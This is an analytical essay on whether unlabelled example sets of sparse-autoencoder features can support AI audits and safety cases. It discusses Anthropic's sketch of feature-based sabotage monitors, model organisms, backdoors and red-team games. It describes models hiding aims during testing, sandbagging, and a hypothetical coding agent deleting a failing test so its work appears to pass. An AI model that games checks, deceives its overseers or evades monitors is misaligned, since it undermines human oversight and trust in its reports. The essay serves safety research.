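# Can Descriptions by Example Support AI Audits and Safety Cases?

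## Features, example sets and safety arguments

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal activity. In a large language model, this activity consists of lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Individual neurons are poor units of explanation because a typical neuron becomes active in unrelated passages. Researchers therefore look for other units. A popular choice is the feature, a direction or unit in the internal activity that they treat as representing something, such as a particular bridge or a bug in code.

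A researcher who has found a feature still has to tell other people what it is. One way is to show them passages of text that activate it, without describing it. Parents teach children the word "dog" in much the same way, and it often works. It is less clear whether these passages alone can support an audit of a model or an argument that the model is safe to use, or whether someone has to put the feature into words first.

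### From internal activity to a dictionary

A feature is usually a pattern across many neurons. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. A layer can have more features than neurons because the features' directions need only be almost perpendicular to one another, and a space of many dimensions holds a huge number of such directions.

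The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features out of a large stock. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activity, **x**, into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero (the sparse code). The decoder then tries to rebuild **x** from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. With slightly simplified symbols, their set-up fits into one formula:

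$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} \underbrace{\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)}_{f_i(\mathbf{x})}\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

F is the number of features. The encoder's weights for feature *i* are **w**ᵢ and *c*ᵢ, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The result, *f*ᵢ(**x**), is the feature's activation. The feature fires when its activation is above zero, and a larger activation means stronger firing. The decoder approximates the original activity by multiplying each activation by that feature's direction, **d**ᵢ, and adding up the products and a constant **b**. Training adjusts all these weights to keep both the approximation error and the sum of the activations small, and keeping the sum small holds most activations at zero.

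A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. For each, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

This training doesn't refer to concepts or words, so each feature it produces has a serial number (such as 34M/31164353) but no meaning attached. Somebody has to describe the feature afterwards by looking at what it does.

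### Making an example set

Researchers run a large body of text through the model and the sparse autoencoder, record where and how strongly each feature activates, and keep some of the passages. The passages they offer as a feature's description are its example set. If the set holds only the passages with the strongest activations, they are called top examples. Templeton and colleagues showed readers passages from the top 20 for each feature, with each token shaded by activation strength, and let them click to see a larger random sample.

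The passages kept as examples affect what a feature appears to represent. The strongest activations of feature 34M/31164353, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, are nearly all mentions of that bridge. Its weaker activations also include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The top examples alone would therefore suggest a single landmark, while a wider sample would suggest a much less specific concept. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the weaker, broader activations: activation strength may track the model's confidence that the concept is present, the feature may fire weakly on related ideas, or the dictionary may be imperfect. They expect the very weakest activations to mean little.

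Later methods often mix the two approaches. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes each feature with up to ten top examples, plus five from each quarter of its range of non-zero activations. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses far fewer examples, describing each feature only by the five token strings that activated it most strongly in about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text.

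The choice of text also determines which features have example sets, because a feature that never fires on that text has no examples, whatever it may represent. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of general text, cut into short pieces, through Google's Gemma 2 9B model and a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share fell to 1%.

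Here is an invented example set, with no label. Try to say what the feature fires on.

> If Mum asks, the car is at the garage until Saturday. Keep the cake at yours.
>
> The invoice was for "consulting", but nobody at the firm was ever consulted.
>
> The tanks looked real from the air, though two men could lift one.
>
> A hoverfly has no sting, but birds leave it alone because it is striped like a wasp.

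"Lying" describes the car and the invoice, but it fits the tanks poorly, and a hoverfly cannot lie. "Deception" covers more of the examples, if we accept that insects can deceive. "One thing passing for another" covers all four, but it would also cover a wax apple and an actor playing Hamlet, and we can't tell from the passages whether the feature fires on those. A reader might still sort a fifth passage correctly without choosing among these phrases, which is a large part of the appeal of presenting the examples without a label.

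### Putting the set into words

Researchers generally want a label for a feature, which is a description of it in words, and they usually get one from a language model that has read an example set. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token passages per feature, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked it for an interpretation. A language model then used each label to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing the labels costs about $200 per million features, which largely explains why labels are so common.

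One of their real features fires on fragments such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and on the word "regression". The resulting label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal, where a person might have written only "going back". The choice of passages also affects the wording. Paulo and colleagues found that top examples tend to yield crisp labels that miss much of what the feature fires on, while examples sampled evenly across activation strengths can yield labels too broad to mean much.

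A feature's examples do not determine its label. The data behind *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failures in automatic labelling, pair each feature's 20 activating passages with three independently generated explanations. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a feature with two labels. The human label is "Physical/human-body-related verbs", while the machine-written one describes words for physical actions and states that involve force or effort. The word "sleep" would fit the human label but hardly fit the machine-written one.

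*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model that writes a label directly from a feature's direction, without using example passages. However, its training data came from existing labels, so it still depends indirectly on the older method of labelling from passages.

### Audits and safety cases

An audit, in the sense most relevant to features, is an investigation of a model for unwanted behaviour, aims or internal processes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, and counts sparse autoencoders among the auditor's tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for work in which outside experts assess a developer's systems and practices against standards and verify the developer's safety claims. Such an auditor might well have to judge an argument that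 relies on a feature, even if they never examine the feature themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, defined a safety case in August 2024 as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in one specific setting, such as a training run or a deployment. AISI also quotes a fuller definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a body of evidence to support the argument and a case that is compelling, comprehensible and valid. Safety engineers in other industries used safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025), Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. They added that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

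Developers have moved towards safety cases anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

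Anthropic has sketched how an imaginary developer could use a dictionary in such a case to rule out sabotage by a very capable model. The developer lists relevant human concepts, such as deception and secret agendas, has a weaker model label every feature in the dictionary, and picks out the features whose labels match the list. Experiments with prompts and with artificial changes to the model's activity add further candidates. Researchers examine only this small group by hand, so which features they see depends heavily on the labels. The developer then monitors the features of concern whenever the model runs. Anthropic presents the sketch as hypothetical and does not think that any of its sketches fully deals with the risk.

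### The case for stopping at the examples, and the worry about it

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that can be stated briefly in words. They consider it enough for a person to grasp the feature intuitively and so be able to tell passages that activate it from passages that do not. They therefore score features using only passages, without labels.

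One reason to take this view is that the right word may not exist. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that machines and humans divide up the world differently. They point to move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and if a general idea lay behind it, nobody has identified it. In chess, researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, although chess players had no name for them. If a language model contains features of this sort, a label in ordinary English will describe the closest human concept instead of the feature itself.

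The other reason is that whoever writes a label may be wrong. *SAGE* (2025) criticises labels that a model writes in a single pass, because they often go unchecked and can miss features that fire on several distinct patterns. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) concludes that no consistent method exists for telling from a feature's description whether it will behave as expected. Even an accurate label can mislead if its words are too familiar. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017. Its activity did correlate with sentiment, but the name invites people to assume that the network's concept of sentiment matches their own. The same mistake would be much more serious with a label like "deception". Example passages at least record where a feature fired, though someone chose which ones to show.

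Hewitt and colleagues want new words as well as examples, and their reasons show what a set of examples lacks on its own. They suggest imagining that we had no word "house" and had to describe one every time. Speech would be slow, and we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Similarly, an auditor cannot easily put the four invented passages in the middle of a sentence, or qualify them with "but only when the user is the one fooled". It is also unclear whether a rule that a model must not deceive people covers the birthday cake. Finally, there would be too much to read. About 12 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens, and twenty passages for each would make 240 million passages.

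Whether these difficulties are fatal or merely inconvenient depends on what people need to do with an example set, and the answer may differ from one operation to the next. An auditor or the writer of a safety case would want to be able to:

- offer the set as evidence in an argument whose conclusion is a claim, something true or false;
- apply it to a new input and decide whether the feature should fire there;
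- name the feature briefly and combine it with others;
- check the examples against a written policy, and add up the verdicts (judgements on single examples) over many features;
- use example sets to back a denial, such as "no feature encodes deception";
- turn the set into words, a pattern or a new term, knowing what gets lost on the way;
- do these things in the audits that developers actually run.

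## Where a safety argument needs a claim and where it accepts examples

Anyone who uses an example set in a safety case has to decide where in the argument to put it. Safety engineers have separate conventions for claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them.

### The parts of a written argument

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, for example in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) sets out its rules. A rectangle at the top contains the overall claim, for instance that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given environment. Narrower claims below support it, and circles at the bottom refer to evidence such as test reports and analyses.

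The notation has six kinds of element, and an example set fits into two of them.

| Element | What it holds | Can it hold an example set? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | one claim, written as a full sentence | No |
| Strategy | a short description of the reasoning between goals | No |
| Solution | a reference to an item of evidence | Yes |
| Context | a reference to some document or artefact, or a definition | Yes, by reference |
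| Assumption | a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | No |
| Justification | a statement of the author's reasons | No |

The working group's glossary defines a claim as a proposition that the author asserts and that is "a true or false statement". A goal states a claim, so it needs a subject and a verb, as in "System X can tolerate single component failures". A solution makes no claim, so it needs only a noun phrase, such as "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" (a fault tree is a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause a hazard). An author who wants to comment on how well a piece of evidence supports a goal has to write the comment as a separate goal.

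The four invented passages about a car, an invoice, some tanks and a hoverfly are neither true nor false as a description of a feature. They can go in a circle and support a claim, but they cannot be the claim. This may look like a rule about diagrams, but it comes from logic. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who work on safety-critical systems, have developed a stricter approach to such arguments called Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, treat claims as logical propositions and evidence as a description of, or pointer to, some observation or experiment. They want the claims at each step to entail the claim above:

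$$(s \wedge c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_n) \Rightarrow p$$

Here *p* is the parent claim, the *c*'s are the claims beneath it, and *s* is a side-claim that closes any gap. For example, if each *c* addresses one hazard, *s* is the claim that the list of hazards is complete. Every letter has to stand for something true or false. If we replace *c*₁ with four passages of text, the formula becomes meaningless rather than false. For the same reason, we can't negate an example set or infer one from another.

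Showing unlabelled passages might be taken to make the claim "this feature fires on things like these", which could be a goal in a safety argument. But the truth of that claim depends on what "like these" covers, and the examples were supposed to spare us from answering that. The GSN working group warns authors about words such as "appropriate", "normal" and "effective", and the same warning should apply to "like", because these words mean almost nothing until someone defines them in terms that a reader can check.

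A claim written as a sentence can still be ambiguous. The working group gives the example "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", which has at least five correct readings. Labels can be just as ambiguous, and a careful example set may well tell a reader more about a feature than a careless label does. But the example set still needs an accompanying sentence before it can support an argument.

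Examples can also help fix the meaning of a claim. A context element may refer to an artefact, so an author could write "the model does not deceive users" and attach a file of transcripts to show what counts as deceiving. The transcripts would help define the term but would not replace its definition.

### What was measured and what it means

Getting from a file of passages to a claim about a model takes two steps, and most of the risk is in the second. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) first use the evidence to justify a claim about "something measured", then argue from that to a claim about "something useful". In software testing, the measured claim might be that engineers ran a set of tests and achieved a certain coverage of the code, and the useful claim might be that the program contains no unreachable code. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield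 and Rushby, 2024) explains that the first claim states what the evidence is and the second states what it means.

For a feature, the two claims might read:

- Measured: "Of all the passages in this 10-million-token sample, feature 812,004 fired most strongly on the twenty in Appendix B."
- Useful: "Feature 812,004 fires whenever the model is deceiving its user."

The measured claim is true or false, and it contains no label. It refers to the example set, which is not itself a claim, as "the twenty in Appendix B". So an argument can start from examples without anyone saying what they have in common. But a safety case needs the useful claim, and nobody can write that without a word like "deceiving".

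*Understanding* (2026), which maps the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding onto Assurance 2.0, says the approach's claims "interpret evidence rather than merely list it". An unlabelled set of examples, however good, only lists evidence, so someone still has to interpret it.

The measured claim also needs more support than the passages alone. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to package evidence with its provenance, its results and the methods and tools used to produce it, and count a whole test campaign as evidence, rather than a single test. For an example set, the package would include the body of text, the dictionary, the rule for choosing passages and the number of passages the rule left out. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether someone picked the twenty passages because they looked good.

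How far the evidence supports the useful claim is a separate matter. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well the evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this comes from the statistician I. J. Good and his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing:

$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

*P*(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing evidence *E* if claim *C* is true, and *P*(*E* | ¬*C*) is its probability if *C* is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a weight of zero.

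Suppose an auditor thinks that a feature fires on anything that passes for something else, and the only alternative is that it fires on lies. The twenty top examples all show people lying. Both claims fit these examples, since a lie passes for the truth, but the alternative predicts them more strongly. If the examples have a probability of 0.6 under the broad claim and 0.9 under the alternative (all probabilities here are invented), their weight is log₁₀(0.6/0.9), or about −0.18, which counts slightly against the broad claim. Suppose the feature also fires on a passage about the striped hoverfly, which looks like a wasp. If the probabilities for that passage are 0.3 and 0.01, its weight is about 1.5 in favor of the broad claim.

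Bloomfield and Rushby generalize from this kind of calculation: a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but not surprising if the claim is also true. Twenty more lies would add little because they would be expected given the first piece of evidence alone. Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect people to use such measures for informal reasoning rather than precise calculation. This is sensible because nobody knows the true probabilities here. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies their method to AI, points out that Bloomfield and Rushby also give no threshold for sufficient weight.

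A problem from the Second World War shows how the step between the two claims can go wrong. The US Army Air Force asked its statisticians where to add armour to its bombers. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These figures left out the planes that hadn't returned. The returning planes had survived their fuselage damage, while planes with badly damaged engines had mostly crashed. Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour to the engines, even though the fuselages of the returning planes had more holes per square foot.

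Top examples have the same defect because they come only from passages on which the feature fired. If all twenty show deception, we learn something about how often the model is processing deception when the feature fires strongly. But a safety case usually needs to establish how often the feature fires when the model is deceiving someone. Estimating that requires including deceptive passages on which the feature did not fire, and no set of top examples contains them, however large.

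### Words and examples in Anthropic's sketch

Good's measure can also help explain why an audit might need to look inside a model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model which hides an aim during testing can leave the same record of behaviour as one without such an aim. If the record is equally likely either way, its weight is zero. They conclude that a claim about the absence of hidden aims or deception needs evidence from the model's internals, although they don't think interpretability is mature enough to supply it alone.

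In Anthropic's imaginary safety case, sketched in 2024, Roger Grosse tries to use that sort of evidence. The developer in this scenario has a model that may be capable of causing a catastrophe and of sabotaging the tests meant to catch it. The developer wants to show that the model cannot sabotage the organisation's work or undermine oversight without setting off a monitor built from features, and that it cannot behave differently in testing and deployment without being caught. Grosse numbers the steps under S (setup), M (mitigations) and V (validation). All the results are invented and optimistic.

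Setup begins with step S1.1, in which the developer selects features by matching their written labels to a list of concepts linked to sabotage. The model that writes the labels has to be weak enough that it doesn't raise sabotage concerns of its own, since otherwise it might mislabel features on purpose. Anthropic admits that only a more dangerous model may be able to interpret the subtlest features. The developer would then first need some way to trust that model.

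Seth and Sankarapu cite research that casts doubt on using automatically labelled features to detect deception, so this reliance on labels is a weakness. The sketch's other route is to prompt or push the model into misalignment and see which features activate. This route works by example, because a feature can qualify regardless of its label. The developer still needs words to write the instructions and to recognise the result as misalignment.

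In step S1.2, people examine the remaining features and sort them into two groups. A feature of moderate concern, such as one for deception, may fire in a harmless conversation but could indicate a problem if it fires often. A feature of high concern, such as one for intent to carry out a harmful plan, should fire so rarely in harmless situations that firing once justifies ending the session. The researchers would presumably read example passages to make this judgement. It depends partly on what the feature means and partly on how often it fires in harmless situations, which they could measure by counting.

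Once the model is running, the monitor compares numbers with thresholds (M1.1), which requires neither a label nor an example set. The session ends if a high-concern feature fires, and if such features fire more than a handful of times, the developer reverts to a weaker model. The monitor highlights moderate-concern features to the user, who will need some description in words to understand the highlight. Where privacy agreements allow, researchers also read the transcripts behind serious alarms. Each transcript is a new example that a person has to interpret before deciding whether the model was planning anything.

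The defence against hidden behaviour depends much more heavily on words. In step M1.2 the developer gives the model the same test twice. One version opens by saying that this is an unmonitored conversation with a real person, and the other by saying that it is a test before deployment. The developer adjusts one or more "truth features", which seem to track whether the model treats a statement as true, so that the model acts as if it believes the opening statement. If the model performs much better when it believes it is unmonitored, it was probably holding back in the test. The developer also stages opportunities to misbehave and checks whether the model takes them.

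An example set would be a poor basis for this experiment. The passages that activate a truth feature don't show what happens when someone amplifies it, so the developer also has to check that changing the feature alters behaviour the way a change in belief would (V1.3). The conclusion relies on a fairly specific interpretation of the feature, even if the developer doesn't insist on the word "truth".

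Step M1.3 is simpler. The developer never uses the features in training, so that training does not reward the model for suppressing them. This step involves only a record of how the developer trained the model, not labels or examples.

### Validation on models that misbehave

In its sketch, Anthropic treats the features as detectors, which the developer validates by checking what they detect. Anthropic does not claim that the dictionary describes the model's computations correctly, or even that the model reasons with separate features.

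The claim "the model has a deception feature" may be what Elgin calls a felicitous falsehood, an idealisation that helps people understand something without being strictly true. *Understanding* places such falsehoods among the modelling assumptions of safety cases, where authors can defend them with side-claims and an assessment of confidence. The developer in the sketch can leave this claim out of the argument entirely, provided that the detector works.

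To find out, the developer needs model organisms, which are models deliberately made misaligned so that researchers can study them. In step V1.1 the developer tests three, chosen to represent the most plausible kinds of malign AI. If features keep their interpretation when a base model goes through further training, the developer can check whether the base model's features catch misbehaviour in the three organisms. If their interpretation changes, the developer has to repeat the entire setup for each organism, without using any information about how it was made.

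The reason for this choice resembles an example in Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto. Engineers have validated an oracle, the procedure that decides whether a test result is correct, on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. Unless the engineers know more about the oracle, the earlier validation tells them nothing about the changed requirements, so it gets a weight of zero as evidence. Similarly, an example set from an earlier version of a model may still describe the feature perfectly, but somebody has to show that it does so for the new version.

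In the imagined results, at least some features of concern fire in every "instance of defection", the sketch's term for the organisms' misbehaviour, and they don't fire in situations that the developer believes to be benign. Switching the features off also prevents the harmful behaviour. This evidence consists mostly of examples, and they are better than a feature's top twenty because the developer starts from the misbehaviour and then checks whether the features fire. This would reveal any misbehaviour that the features miss, which a list of top examples leaves out.

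Step V1.2 concerns features that the dictionary may have missed, especially a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in a specific context. The developer estimates the number of training examples needed to insert a backdoor reliably (*b*) and the number of repetitions needed for a dictionary to learn a feature (*r*). Dictionary training should then use at least a fraction *r*/*b* of the model's original training data. If a backdoor needed 1,000 examples and a feature needed 50 repetitions, 5% of the data would be enough on average. This assumes that a deliberate backdoor needs fewer examples than misalignment that arises by accident. The calculation doesn't require interpreting any feature.

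The last test is a game (V1.4). A red team builds a misaligned model meant to defect undetected in a specific context, and a blue team runs the whole procedure to catch it. The red team knows the procedure but not the particular features. It can build the model any way it likes if it can explain how real training could produce something similar, for example through poisoned data. In the sketch, the blue team always wins. The safety argument uses these models as examples to infer that the procedure would catch others too. Their relevance depends on the red team's explanation in words.

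### Where the sketch could fail

One of the problems Anthropic lists is that a feature for intent to carry out a harmful plan can be expected to fire when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. It may be hard to distinguish this from the model considering a harmful plan itself. There may be no set of features that catches every malign plan and doesn't fire during ordinary fiction. Top examples are unlikely to resolve this, since the same set could include both a passage in which a villain plots and one in which the model plots.

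Missing features are another problem, which Anthropic calls hard, especially for backdoors. The experiments in V1.2 might show that the developer needs an impractical amount of data. A feature may also be harmless in one circuit (a group of features that act together) and worrying in another. And what a feature represents could change during a long conversation, so that the monitor no longer tracks the right thing.

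The red-blue game has no obvious point at which an auditing procedure passes. If the red team wins a round, and the blue team then improves its methods and wins from then on, the blue team may have become good only at catching the kinds of model that this red team builds. Real misalignment might not resemble the red team's model organisms.

The switching-off experiment does not establish the developer's main claim, that the model *cannot* commit sabotage without triggering the features. In three organisms, on the occasions tested, the bad behaviour stopped when those features were switched off, which is good evidence that they were involved. But a different combination of features, or some process that features describe badly, might produce the same behaviour in another model or in the same model on another task. Switching features off can also do general damage. A model that can no longer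 plan anything will not plan sabotage, so the developer would want to check whether it can still plan harmless tasks.

More organisms would help, and so would finding the features before looking at any of the misbehaviour. But even if the same features were involved in every experiment, however many were run, that would not show that a model can't carry out sabotage without them. The developer would also need to claim that the organisms cover all the ways a model might carry out sabotage. This is the least certain claim in the argument, and it is the sort of side-claim that Bloomfield and Rushby require for a list of hazards.

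### A detector whose meaning nobody knows

The sketch suggests a strong argument that features don't need labels. Even if nobody can say what feature 812,004 represents, the developer can still write, "Feature 812,004 fired in all 360 recorded defections and in 3 of 10,000 benign sessions." This is a full sentence that is either true or false, so it could go straight into a GSN goal. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept claims about probabilities, such as a probability of failure below 1 in 10,000. The argument could therefore continue to "if the model attempts sabotage, the monitor will fire at least 95% of the time", again without a label. Doctors can use a blood marker to detect a disease without knowing what the marker does in the body, and by the same reasoning an auditor could use a feature without knowing what it represents.

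Detectors like this already exist. A supervised probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal activity, using examples they have already sorted into categories such as honest and deceptive. It needs no dictionary or feature labels. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic concealment scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Anthropic notes that a safety case could use probes much as it would use features.

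It seems right that a feature can enter a safety argument without a name. The first difficulty with relying on error rates instead is that they have to be extremely low. If the probes' 1% rate of false alarms applied to whole sessions, 500 harmless sessions would produce five false alarms on average, and under the sketch's rule the developer would be close to withdrawing the model. Even the invented rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce five false alarms in about 17,000 sessions, a small number of sessions for a popular product.

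The rate of missed defections is even harder to estimate. Zero misses in 360 independent trials would imply, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. But the 360 defections came from three organisms, and what matters is whether the detector would work on a fourth kind of misalignment. If the organisms are treated as the sample, three successes out of three are compatible, at the same confidence level, with failure on up to 63% of kinds. Even that figure assumes that the three were drawn at random from all possible kinds of misalignment, which nobody can do.

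Safety engineers know this problem from aviation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. Showing by tests alone that an airliner's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. Engineers need much less testing because they start with good reasons to think the system has few or no faults. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. That confidence comes from understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby want to be nearly complete. A feature with excellent error rates but no known meaning adds very little to that understanding.

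Labeling a feature with a meaning also helps people decide what to test. A developer who thinks that a feature represents harmful intent will try it on fictional villains, war novels and crime reports before relying on it. A developer who knows the feature only by its number may measure the false-alarm rate on office emails and find out after launch that the detector flags fictional villains. The label can be wrong and still be useful here, because it only has to lead to a test that might make the detector fail.

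Even if a feature is never labeled, the safety case still has to state some things in words. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines the claim "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". The evidence for this claim might show that the monitor can detect attacks, but not that it does so in time. If that doubt is serious and nobody can remove it, the case fails to establish its top claim. A feature monitor also needs a time limit, because an alarm raised after the sabotage is finished counts as a detection in the statistics but doesn't prevent anything. The developer has to write down this limit and which models and uses the error rates apply to.

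Above all, someone has to define what counts as a defection, and "benign" needs a definition just as much. Suppose the organisms also produced 40 sessions in which a coding agent deleted a failing test to make its work appear to pass, and feature 812,004 fired in none of them. The detector caught 360 of 400 defections, or 90%, if deleting the test counts as a defection, and all 360 if it counts only as bad work. The detector's error rate therefore depends on a definition that has nothing to do with the feature.

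The developer could try to define defection by example too, with a context element that refers to 50 transcripts of defections and 50 of harmless sessions. That would settle how to classify those 100 transcripts. For any other transcript, someone would have to decide which group it resembles more, and a second person might decide differently.

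## Applying a set of examples to new inputs

A reader applies a feature's example set by judging how much a new passage resembles the examples. An auditor with access to the model doesn't need to do this for a single input, because they can run it and see whether the feature fires. But an audit also covers inputs that nobody has run yet, such as next month's conversations. The auditor also has to interpret cases where a feature doesn't fire. A supposed deception feature that stays at zero through a long session is reassuring only if we had good reason to expect it to fire on a lie.

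So a description has to let us predict what the feature will do on inputs outside the set. Several research groups have measured how well examples support such predictions without a label.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose adapted an older exercise in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. Their version uses passages and runs as follows for each feature:

1. Sort the feature's activations by strength and divide them into ten groups of equal size (deciles).
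2. Choose a decile at random and take four passages from it, each 32 tokens long, with marks around the tokens on which the feature fired.
3. Add an intruder, which is a passage that activates some other feature but not this one. Mark some of its tokens at random, about as many as in the other four.
4. Show all five to a person or a language model and ask which is the intruder.

In an earlier version by Paulo and Belrose, from July 2025, people found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features. In the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, the figure was 64% across 105 features. For the strongest activations, people were right 78% of the time in both versions. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model with 135 million parameters.

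If we assume that people either saw the pattern or guessed blindly, an average score of 64% means they saw it about 55% of the time. Scores varied widely between features, with a third above 80% and one in seven below 30%.

The features that were easy for people were mostly easy for language models too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's (1 would mean identical rankings). Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, found the intruder only 27% of the time. People tended to score higher than the language models, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that the models weren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

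They conclude that other activating examples are enough to decide whether a passage should activate a feature. This seems right for the best third of their features, at least in this task. The conclusion is too strong for the rest, and the task is easier than an auditor's in several ways.

The human subjects were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know far more about features than most people. When two people worked on the same 40 features, their scores correlated at 0.87, but each saw only three to five sets per feature.

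None of the intruders were near misses, which are passages that closely resemble the examples but don't activate the feature. In the paper's illustration, a feature for units of measurement activates on "2000 kg of steel", and another passage is about walking a dog. A reader with only a vague idea of the feature could tell these apart. "Two lorries of steel" would be a much better test, since it gives a quantity without a standard unit.

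The marks also help, by showing the reader which words matter in the four genuine passages. In the intruder, they may fall on words that obviously have nothing in common with the others. A new input in an audit has no marks, because predicting them is part of the reader's task. Two tests that use labels suggest that the lack of marks matters. Human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the test that marks the tokens in question, but only 0.48 with the one that asks about the whole passage.

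Finally, the reader knows that exactly one passage doesn't belong, so they only need to choose the least similar one. But an auditor with a single new passage has to decide how similar it must be to belong.

### Strong examples and weak ones

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. Llama 3.1 70B looked for the intruder in tests of 3,700 features. If a feature had one meaning and were simply on or off, Llama could find the intruder only by guessing. But with four passages from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, it picked the weak one 51% of the time.

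A reader who has seen only a feature's top examples will often think that a weaker one doesn't belong, although the feature fires on both. A top-twenty list usually covers only a small part of the strongest tenth of the feature's activations.

When the four passages were weak and the intruder was strong, Llama identified the intruder only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the weak passages varied so much that one of them usually looked stranger than the strong one. Whatever the reason, a reader who has seen only weak activations may not form a clear idea of the feature either.

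Weak activations still carry information. In the original task, accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest decile of activations than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% in every decile.

### Comparing passages without a reader

A computer can apply an example set by measuring resemblance directly. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. To score a feature, Paulo and Belrose take a passage on which it fires (**q**₊) and compare it with *N* other passages on which it fires (**e**⁺) and *N* on which it doesn't (**e**⁻):

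$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\mathbf{q}_+, \mathbf{e}^+_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\mathbf{q}_+, \mathbf{e}^-_i)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the new passage has an average similarity of 0.6 to the firing passages and 0.2 to the others, Δ₊ is 0.4, so the passage is more similar to the firing passages, as expected. The same formula with the two groups swapped gives Δ₋ for a passage on which the feature doesn't fire. Paulo and Belrose turn these differences into a score called the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

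With an off-the-shelf embedding model, this score correlated at only 0.42 with the human intruder scores. Paulo and Belrose suspect that such models can't use the marks around the activating tokens. If so, they would compare whole passages even when the feature fires on one word.

Paulo and Belrose then trained a small embedding model on example sets from about 300 features of a different language model, and the correlation rose to 0.78. So a program can learn to use examples if it is trained on other features. The training still depended somewhat on labels, because they chose those 300 features partly by how well the features' labels predicted activations. The correlation shows that the score ranks features roughly as people do, but not how often the method would be right about a particular passage.

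### Teaching grandmasters with chess positions

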